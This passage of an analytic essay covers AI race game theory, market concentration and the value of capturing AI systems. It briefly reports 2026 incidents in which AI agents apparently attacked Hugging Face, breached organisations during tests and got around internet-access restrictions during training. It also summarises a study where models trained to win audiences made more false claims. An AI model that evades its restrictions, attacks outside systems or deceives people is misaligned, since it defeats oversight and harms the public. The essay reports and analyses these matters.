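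A LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes the idea that developers are trapped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The essay argues that the AI race fits this description only if the risk of doom is low.

Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of doom and q the chance that a system causes doom. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once

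q > W/(W + D)

This threshold for the probability of doom is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, a side does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to build, it does better by building too, because it might win.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will turn up. Both outcomes are stable, so an agreement depends more on each side being able to check that the other has stopped building than on punishment.

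A smaller prize lowers the level of risk at which a pause becomes stable. With D at 9, cutting W from 1 to 0.4 lowers this threshold from 10 to about 4 percent. This is a second way competition for users might calm a race, as long as the commercial profits and national advantages that also make up W fall too.

Tan and the LessWrong essay agree about what to do when a rival is certain to build, but not about whether that is certain. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, whereas the essay allows for the possibility that both sides stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing may be part of the reason a rival is certain to build.

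The essay models only two sides, and an agreement between them requires both to think the risk is above the threshold. A developer who believes its own precautions are unusually good may put the risk at 2 percent and see a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a stag hunt. With six developers, one such optimist is enough to prevent an agreement.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it weakened that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the leader's rule in the Armstrong model when everyone has full information, which is to be only as careful as its lead allows.

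Within months, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. OpenAI found in July that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, said that the company had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

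On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of an existential one, will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The pauses count against the strongest version of that claim, since a company gave up a planned release while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30.

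The pauses still fit the rest of Tan's analysis fairly well. A cost cancels out only if both players share it, and these incidents imposed private costs on the developers responsible. Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Customers are also reluctant to buy agents that their maker can't control. Tan proposes increasing such private costs by requiring developers to deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if the disaster were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

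The summer's events are weaker evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, because the pauses were short and covered particular kinds of work, so a rival had little reason to change its plans. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

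Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from going faster. Its audits might still make the race less dangerous.

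### Failures without a captor

Even if the developers get through the race safely, and several AI systems compete without anybody steering them against their users, things could still go badly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes one way this could happen. Companies adopt AI tools that manage staff and make deals, and the companies that automate most fully outcompete the others. The automated companies increasingly trade among themselves. People at first enjoy the cheap goods, but the companies serve human needs less and less, and they eventually use up land, water and air that people need to live.

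No company in the story sets out to harm anyone. A manager who puts people first loses business to one who does not, and replacing any single company would not change the outcome. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because it does not depend on who takes part. Nobody has captured anything, so there is no prize for competition to make less valuable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader version of the argument. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. This dependence protects people much as a stationary bandit's need for taxpayers does. If AI does the work more cheaply, the dependence disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens.

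They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of output for over a century. Most people can buy things because they can sell their work. If wages fell to almost nothing and nobody redistributed the income from AI, a boycott by every household might remove 10 percent of demand instead of 70, and companies could survive it.

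A firm that keeps people in charge of investment or purchasing will fall behind a competitor that lets a faster AI system decide. Workers see less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes AI even more attractive to employers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human control to spread from the economy to government. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape its laws. They do not think that making each AI system obey its designers would prevent this, because the designers face the same competitive pressure.

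In a mild outcome, people would grow richer through shares or a basic income but have less influence over the economy. In a severe one, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities. This resembles capture by someone who no longer needs people, except that no particular person has to be removed or persuaded.

*Gradual Disempowerment* presents a series of arguments rather than a forecast from data, and some steps are weaker than others. People can own AI companies and vote to tax them before wages disappear, and owners can tell a company what to produce. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. A crisis along the way might prompt people to act, as the incidents of 2026 prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to act.

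A single planner could in principle avoid this failure, since no rival could undercut it for keeping people employed. But it would do so only if its objective required it, and control of that objective would be more valuable to capture than control of any one competing system, which is the problem that having several systems was meant to reduce. Alternatively, a rule could bind all the competitors, such as a tax on AI profits that pays for a basic income. This would change the pressure on every company without giving anyone control of them all.

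### Training models to win customers and votes

Competition can also change what individual AI systems do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Another AI model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred.

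They compared each trained model with its original version on how often the audience chose its messages and how often a separate AI model found a problem with them. The table gives the results for the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original | Messages with false claims, before and after | Other problems, before and after |
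| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | populist rhetoric 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | populist rhetoric 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | encouraging harmful behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | encouraging harmful behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

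False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was for Qwen on social media, where the rate rose 189 percent, from about 2 posts in 100 to 5. The exception was Llama on social media, whose posts became more accurate. For sales, El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the original Llama and the trained one. People picked the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56 percent, which suggests that the simulated customers were a fair guide to real ones, at least for that task.

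Nobody told these models to deceive anyone, so the deception did not result from capture. The audience judged only the messages and did not return later to complain about a product, so it rewarded harm it couldn't see. Real customers return goods and write reviews, which would discourage deception, but voters and news readers rarely get such clear feedback.

The deception also accounted for little of the models' success. Llama won nearly 6 percentage points more sales contests than an even split, while its rate of false claims rose by only 0.3 points. Most of its extra wins must have come from pitches in which the checking model found nothing false. A developer that could identify the false pitches could therefore have discarded them and lost very few sales. El and Zou's checking model could compare each message with the original product description, which a customer usually can't do.

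## Market concentration and the size of the rent

If only two or three firms can afford to build the best AI models, people who dislike a captured system may have to either accept its bias or use a much worse product. Economists have a standard formula that relates firms' market shares to their profits, but it covers only the commercial rent, which is the profit from selling AI. The control rent, which comes from steering what AI does, can be large even when the formula predicts small profits.

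### From market shares to profit margins

Suppose several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. When a firm sells an extra unit, the market price falls slightly, and the firm earns a little less on everything else it sells. A large firm loses more this way than a small one, so it stops expanding while the price is still well above its costs. The margin of firm i is then

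(p − cᵢ) / p = sᵢ / ε

where p is the price, cᵢ is what one more unit costs the firm, sᵢ is its share of the market, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Weighting each firm's margin by its share and adding them up gives

average margin = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / ε = HHI / ε

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. Regulators usually write the shares as percentages, so a monopolist scores 10,000 instead of 1.

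If the elasticity of demand is 2, a monopolist's margin is 50 percent. At the same elasticity, four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.30 and an average margin of 15 percent. Four equal firms have an HHI of 0.25 and a margin of 12.5 percent.

| Number of equal firms | HHI | Average margin at an elasticity of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% |
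| 2 | 5,000 | 25% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 25 | 400 | 2% |

Most of the fall in margins comes from the first few competitors, as *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues for AI. On this reasoning, a handful of developers would benefit customers nearly as much as many would. The preprint also points out that concentrated firms make larger profits, which a government could tax to spread the gains from automation. If regulators open the market to competition, the government has to find that money elsewhere.

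### Where the formula misleads

In the market with unequal shares, the largest firm has a margin of 20 percent and the smallest 5 percent. All four firms sell at the same price, so the largest spends 80 cents to produce a dollar's worth of AI and the smallest spends 95 cents. The largest firm is large because its costs are lower. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint on the AI supply chain, recounts that the economist Carl Shapiro made this objection in 2019, arguing that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, without any weakening of competition.

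The HHI also depends on what counts as one firm. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts the shares of generative AI spending at the end of 2023 at 39 percent for OpenAI, 30 percent for Microsoft and 7 percent for Google. Counted separately, these three firms contribute 2,470 points to the index. But Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and counting the two as one supplier raises the contribution to 4,810. A captor who wanted to steer GPT-4 had only one target, even though customers could buy from two sellers.

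Firms may compete on price instead of quantity. If customers regard two products as interchangeable, each seller gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches cost, however concentrated the market is. Korinek and Vipra judged in November 2024 that AI developers were close to this point, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. Their evidence included a leaderboard based on blind comparisons of models' answers, where OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one.

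Nobody has a reliable figure for the elasticity. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) handled by OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models that were 10 percent cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. With market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the formula then gives a margin of 500 percent of the price, which is impossible. The estimate compares different models, and cheap models are often cheap because they are worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at $1.96 per million tokens, was used very heavily, while a small Qwen model at 5 cents was used little. *State of AI* interprets the flat trend as a sign that makers of proprietary models can charge more for critical work. That may well be true, but the same trend would appear if customers switched instantly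 between models of equal quality.

Market share describes one moment, and the formula does not account for how a leader's expectations about the future affect its prices. A leader that expects to lose its lead within months may price very differently from one that feels safe. A leader may also accept losses now to gain customers it can charge later.

A margin over running costs is also different from a rent, because firms have to pay for training out of it. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and each developer spends $2 billion a year training new models. With n equal firms and an elasticity of 2, each firm earns $50 billion divided by n² before paying for training. Five firms earn $2 billion each, which exactly covers training, so this market has a 10 percent margin and no commercial rent. The entry condition has the same form as in Tullock's contest, where another bidder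 joins only if V/n² exceeds the cost of entering.

### Why the frontier may narrow

Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost of building AI pushes the market towards a few firms, or even one. Training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to particular tasks) costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. By one estimate, the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. The same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost over many industries as well as many customers.

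Spending on computing for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. If the $2 billion training cost in the example triples to $6 billion and customers still spend $100 billion, three firms would each earn only $5.6 billion before training costs, so only two can survive. Their margin rises to 25 percent, and each earns $12.5 billion before training costs. Each keeps the remaining $6.5 billion as commercial rent because a third firm would lose money. If customers' spending also triples, all five firms stay and the rent remains zero.

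So the outcome depends on whether the cost of training grows faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would. Investment has kept growing. According to the OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were heading for $660 billion in 2026, though only part of that pays for training models.

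Running costs may weaken the push towards monopoly. *AI agents*, the French Autorité de la concurrence's summary of an opinion it issued in July 2026, reports that the total cost of running agents for users is well above the cost of training and rises in proportion to use. A firm with ten times the users then has nearly ten times the bill, so its size gives it less of an advantage, though it may still get chips and electricity more cheaply. The two accounts are compatible if training costs keep most firms from building a frontier model and running costs limit how far any firm that has one can undercut the others.

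Korinek and Vipra's main precedent is online platforms. In the early 2000s, the hope of monopoly rents drew many firms into markets such as search and social media, where they lost money for years. Most then failed, and the survivors earned those rents. Losses at AI developers could therefore mean that competition will stay fierce, or that firms are competing for a monopoly they expect one of them to win.

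Some of the forces that concentrated platform markets are weaker in AI. A social network is useless without other members, but a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot. User data is a minor source of improvement in AI models. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that such data can even favour firms that are behind, if more of it adds little to what the leader already has.

Korinek and Vipra describe a force toward market concentration that is specific to AI, which they call the intelligence feedback loop. A developer whose internal models write better code can build the next model faster and pull further ahead. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help would leave rivals permanently behind. The loop works only if each advance is not much harder than the last and rivals cannot copy or buy what the leader has.

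New entrants, however, have caught up with the leaders quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had a model in the top three on the public leaderboard 17 months after its founding. By late 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, which had been alone at the top a year and a half earlier. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as evidence that anybody willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. But the ability of very wealthy backers to enter the market is weak evidence about whether a new entrant would serve users any more faithfully.

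### Counting the market in 2026

The most direct estimate of concentration comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a preprint that combines OpenRouter data on 318 models with records of several thousand more. It estimates that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over the past three years, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. At an elasticity of 2, the formula would put the average margin at 23 percent before and 10 percent after.

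The consumer market is more concentrated. France's Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the AI agents sector worldwide, a category that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. Even if the three firms had equal shares, the HHI would be at least 2,350, above the 1,800 at which American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

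The full opinion, Autorité de la concurrence (2026), also cites a June press report that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time. If no firm has more than half, the HHI can be at most about 3,900, and the average margin at an elasticity of 2 would be between 12 and 20 percent. This calculation is unreliable because it uses shares of users, many of whom pay nothing.

Google's growth shows that a company with many existing users can quickly shrink a rival's lead. Gemini went from 400 million monthly users to 900 million in the year to May 2026, and Google could offer it to people who already used its search engine, Android phones and office software. The Autorité found that starting an AI agent business is fairly easy, because a newcomer can build on another company's model, but that growing one is much harder without products like these. If many small firms can enter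 the market but not grow, users have alternatives in principle but may never hear of them.

The leading AI models change often. The OECD defines the frontier as the best quality available at each price. The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight in about three years, and a place there lasted only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

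The eight developers on this frontier do not necessarily make equally good models, because a cheap model of middling quality gets a place if nothing better sells at its price. A captor's power over a user is limited by the gap between the system that person uses and the next best one that would do the same job. That gap is probably tiny for an office worker summarising emails, but it may be large for a laboratory that needs the strongest model on the market. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, which leaves few alternatives for anyone who wants to avoid both governments.

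Open-weight models limit how much worse the alternative can be. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best reasoning models of the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated the gap at about a year.

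With a gap of a few months, people who leave should lose little quality, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models for others, suggests that many customers are slow to move. Many kept using older versions after newer ones came out, probably because they had already built software around them. Demand was also concentrated. Among the 16 model families shown, five took 87.4 percent of the demand, and the overall distribution was about as uneven as a market of six or seven equal families. Dozens of companies can host the same model, which helps with prices and outages but not with the developer's defaults.

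### Profits at each layer

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, and that competition replaced technical progress as the main cause in May 2024. Customers' bills may still rise, since an agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

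Some customers still pay more for better models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also finds that a model that cost 10 percent more to train sells for about 4 percent more, and in a purely price-driven market the money already spent on training would not affect the price. But the premium has to cover the cost of training, and it may leave no rent.

Profits are much larger further up the supply chain. Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train and run most models, had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to the OECD. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate of 98 percent for those in data centres. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent in its 2025 financial year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, where the three largest providers had 74 percent of the world market in 2023. Amazon's cloud division reported operating income of $39.8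 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37 percent. The margins are not directly comparable, because a gross margin leaves out research and administration costs, but both are far above the zero margin of a product sold at cost.

The four-layer example would lead us to expect this pattern. Cheap models are therefore weak evidence that the commercial rent has disappeared. Some of it has probably moved to chips and computing.

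Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study how market power over AI affects its buyers. In their model, businesses in one sector of a country's economy can use AI to replace workers. A foreign monopolist supplies the AI and can charge both a usage fee for each unit and an access fee for using it at all.

The access fee reduces the number of businesses. Each business in the sector sets its price at a fixed markup over its cost, and new ones open until their profits just cover their fixed costs. If each business faces a demand elasticity of 4, a quarter of its revenue is left to cover those costs. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year in the sector and each business pays $5 million in fixed costs. Each then needs revenue of $20 million, so the sector supports 50 businesses. An access fee of $5 million doubles the revenue each one needs to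 $40 million, so 25 remain. The supplier collects $125 million, and customers lose half the variety.

In this example, a usage fee raises businesses' prices but doesn't change the number of businesses. With the same markup, each extra dollar of AI cost adds $1.33 to the price customers pay. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier has a reason to raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton conclude that both need limits.

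Athey and Scott Morton also find that expensive AI can hurt the workers it has displaced. In simpler models, a rise in the price of a labour-saving machine helps the workers it replaced, because employers go back to hiring people. In their model, a monopolist typically sets its fee just below the point at which employers would switch back. The displaced workers crowd into other jobs, which pushes down wages there, and they also pay higher prices because of the fee. Athey and Scott Morton call this a "double harm". The result depends on AI profits leaving the country, which is a reasonable assumption for most of the world but doubtful for the United States, where many of the shareholders live.

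There is little evidence yet on whether AI has increased market power in the wider economy. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study of firm-level data, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. Firms that patented AI inventions raised their markups faster than others, especially in information technology, where AI is the product. These are correlations, and successful firms may simply patent more. The study also found that large incumbents often buy AI start-ups, which can increase market concentration.

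### Power without profit

The control rent can move in the opposite direction from the commercial rent. In the running example, competition cut the cost of leaving a system to $8 a year, including $5 for the trouble of moving, and the total prize to $4 billion. Suppose one developer's system then becomes worth $13 a year more to each user than any other. Everybody on a rival system gains by switching, since moving costs only $5. The leader ends up with all 100 million users, and leaving it costs each of them $18 a year. As with memory worth $10 a year, the bias can rise to 6 and the prize to $6 billion.

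A lead that lasts three months is worth less than a longer one. If the cost of leaving is $18 for a quarter of the year and $8 for the rest, steering is worth about $4.5 billion over the year. Frequent changes of leader also make any single developer riskier to capture, because its users may have left by the time the captor takes control. This is probably the strongest argument that the present market limits the value of capture, but it would fail if one firm's lead became self-reinforcing.

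Competition on price does less to reduce the value of capture. Suppose the captor owns the leading developer and sells below cost, giving each user a discount of $14 a year. Users will then put up with a bias that costs them $32, the earlier $18 plus the $14 discount. The bias rises to 8, and the captor earns $80 per user, or $66 after paying for the discount. The total prize is $6.6 billion, even though the AI business itself records a loss of $1.4 billion.

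In this example, discounts remain profitable until the bias reaches 10, the level under a single planner. The same holds when leaving costs only $8. The captor can then give each user $42 a year, set the bias at 10 and keep $58, so capture is worth $5.8 billion instead of $4 billion. Competition still benefits users, because they get the money, but the steering is as strong as under a single planner. People already accept a similar bargain when they use free services funded by advertisers. The effect would be smaller if users disliked being paid to accept bias, or if developers could not set prices much below zero.

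The HHI can badly mismeasure control for the same reason. If one firm serves 90% of users for free and another sells subscriptions to the remaining 10%, the HHI based on revenue is 10,000 and the second firm appears to be a monopolist, even though the first sets the defaults for 90% of users. Meta's assistant is free in the European Union and carries no advertising there, so an HHI based on sales would hardly count it.

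OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest plans. Users can judge a visible advertisement as a commercial product. The Autorité is more concerned that advertising, partnerships or the rules for choosing which sources and offers to show could influence an agent's answers. Online shops currently get less than 5 percent of their traffic from agents, but that share could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. A shop that depends on an agent for a quarter of its customers would pay a good deal to stay in the agent's answers, even if the developer made no money from users.

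Control is likely to matter most for personal agents, which can book, buy and write messages for their users. Since the middle of 2026, all the large AI companies have released one. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts 29 Google products connected to Gemini and 18 Microsoft products connected to Copilot, through shared data, preferential placement or both. Colville helped write a report on the subject for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so this is an advocate's count. It is still a useful measure of what users would give up by leaving. A person whose agent reads their email, calendar and photographs can quickly try a rival, but the rival may be unable to do much of the same work.

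Colville distinguishes the profits of such an agent from its political power. A firm whose agent chose the news people read could influence them without charging anyone, and a firm whose agent handled their payments and public services could threaten to withdraw it. Colville accepts that the risks are lower where users can easily change agents. Regulators have started to protect users' ability to switch. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates.

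Buyers sometimes pay more than current profits can explain. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for $12.93 billion, which is 86 times the annual revenue of $150 million that Bologa (2026) gives in *AI Antitrust*. Nvidia may expect fast growth, but it is probably also paying for the site's position between developers and their users. The US Department of Justice has been asking whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia's chips, though Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chip makers. The site's revenue is too small to trigger an automatic review by the European Union, whose merger rules are based on turnover, so a deal valued mainly for control can escape that review.

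### What AI firms spend on politics

AI firms also spend money lobbying on the rules they all work under. The OECD warns that dominant firms active at several layers of the AI industry could unduly influence regulation. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. In 2025 each reported about $3 million.

The sums raised for elections are much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both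 figures date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so they understate what the industry spent on the elections.

Adding the two companies' lobbying in 2025 brings this to about $150 million. Four equal bidders in Tullock's contest would spend $3 billion on a prize of $4 billion, so the political spending is about a twentieth of what the running example predicts. The comparison is loose because the money was spent to influence rules for the whole industry, while the example is about steering particular systems. Free-riding should also hold spending down, although, judging by the $125 million, a few donors seem to expect enough gain for themselves to give anyway.

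Some of this money cancels out. Elections aren't lotteries with one ticket per dollar, but if they were, $125 million against $20 million would give Leading the Future an 86 percent chance of getting its way, and each further dollar on one side would mostly offset a dollar on the other. The research on campaign contributions found little sign that they buy legislators' votes. Both sides' spending may still have an effect before any vote if candidates avoid discussing AI for fear of attracting a committee's attention.

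A developer can also influence voters through its assistant. Several hundred million people ask the assistant questions, some about candidates and laws. Anyone who could tilt the answers slightly would not need to buy television time, and the influence would not appear on disclosure forms or in campaign spending records.

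## How separate systems can come under one control

Market shares and developer counts include each company's AI system as a separate choice for users, but the systems are separate choices only if whoever steers one doesn't also steer the others. In the running example, users' ability to switch to an unbiased system cut the value of steering AI from $10 billion a year to $4 billion. If one captor steers every system, users have no unbiased system to switch to, so the captor can set the bias at 10 everywhere and collect the full $10 billion.

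### The last independent system

Suppose ten systems have 10 million users each and one captor already steers nine of them. As long as the tenth is unbiased and can take in anyone who moves, the captor can't raise the bias above 4 and earns $3.6 billion a year. If it also controlled the tenth, it could set the bias at 10 on all of them and earn $10 billion. The tenth system is therefore worth $6.4 billion a year to this captor, but only $0.4 billion to an outsider who biased it as much as the other nine. If the two competed for it in Tullock's lottery, the captor would win 94 percent of the time and spend about $350 million.

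Going from eight systems to nine would have added $0.4 billion. Almost all the gain comes at the end, so a captor who doesn't expect to control every system has little reason to start. New developers and open-weight models make full control harder, because the captor has to deal with each new alternative as it appears. A newcomer could also demand much of the $6.4 billion to sell, which would attract more newcomers.

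This protection depends on the independent system being about as good as the rest. If it is worse, users will put up with more bias before they move to it.

### A lead that keeps growing

The $8 cost of leaving includes $3 because the next best system is slightly worse. If one system became worth $45 a year more to each user than the next best, leaving it would cost $50. Whoever controlled that system could then take $10 billion, even if all its rivals were still in business.

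So far, leads have been short, with developers typically staying on the OECD's frontier for only a few months. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead in artificial general intelligence would stop fading and become self-reinforcing. The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a competing follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they own.

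In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful. The quality gap closes at a rate a as the follower copies the leader, and the gap in use closes at a rate b. Two things push the other way. Wider use gives the leader more to learn from, which widens the quality gap at a rate β, and better AI gets used more, which widens the gap in use at a rate ρ. The lead keeps growing if

βρ > ab

If both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, ab is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below ab, and the lead fades. With both at 0.3, the product is 0.09, which is above ab, and even a small lead grows without limit. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it can run even while the follower keeps copying the leader.

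A shortage of chips slows the leader down, but the leader can spend its extra income on more chips. Let g be the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself and μ the rate at which a lead in income widens it. The condition becomes

βμ > a(g − μ)

With a and g at 0.2, a leader needs a β above 0.6 if μ is 0.05, but a β of 0.2 is enough if μ is 0.1. Sytsma's highest value for μ, 0.1, represents an economy that puts about 10 percent of its output into AI hardware, so staying ahead this way would take something like a wartime effort.

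The lead can also grow through an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement and the quality gap widens by itself (a is negative). Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn values, and in 2,024 of them the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Only about a fifth were of the kind in which the two economies converge.

These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the self-improvement rate, −0.30 to 0.50. With that range, about 2,500 of the runs assumed that the quality gap widens by itself. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The simulations mostly show how much depends on whether AI that improves itself gives its owner a lasting advantage over rivals trying to do the same, and nobody yet knows whether it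 does.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts only once the leader is five times as rich. Measures such as restricting the leader's access to chips can then delay or prevent a hundredfold gap that comes from hardware spending, but they do little once an intelligence explosion is under way.

Gaps between companies in one country probably close faster than gaps between economies, since the companies hire one another's staff, buy the same chips and can study one another's products. But a company would need a much smaller lead to make capture as valuable as it would be with a single planner. A difference in quality worth $45 a year to each user is enough, and it would hardly show up in national income.

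Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a lead so large that nobody could leave. The first project to build artificial general intelligence would decide what principles to train it on, and by default its governing board would have the final say. If the system then improved itself fast enough, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries' armies and stop anyone else from building a rival, becoming a world government without anyone having planned it.

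Forethought says this possibility is worth taking seriously, in a note on a line of research that it doesn't plan to continue. The scenario requires that people can make the system do what its board wants, and that the improvement is very fast, lasts a long time and depends little on anyone outside the project. A developer that must keep buying chips from other companies, or electricity from a public grid, gives those suppliers and their governments a chance to intervene.

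Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because its government has far more force, can watch the company and can take it over. Forethought expects a government would take over the company, probably in haste. Foreign governments might in turn threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, to get access to the model.

If one AI developer can pull decisively ahead, the number of private developers matters less than it seems to. A country could have six developers until one took such a lead, and officials who then took charge of that one would not need to control the other five. Having several developers close behind would still help, because a lead of only a few weeks gives the leader, or a government that seizes it, less time to shut the others out.

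### Owners in common

Companies can also share owners while staying legally separate. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, although Google makes the rival Gemini models, and Nvidia has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) explains that large cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The investors count that spending as revenue and any rise in the value of their stakes as profit. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains.

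A company that owns a stake in a rival AI system loses less when users leave for that rival, which weakens their ability to punish bias by leaving. Suppose users' costs of leaving are spread evenly between $0 and $16, so that a captor who sets the bias at d loses a share d²/32 of its users. A captor with no stake in any other system does best with a bias of about 3.3, at which a third of its users leave. If its company owns a quarter of the rival they move to, and each new user brings that rival $20 a year, the company gets back $5 a year for every user it drives away, and the best bias rises to about 3.4. If the company owned the whole rival, the best bias would be 4.

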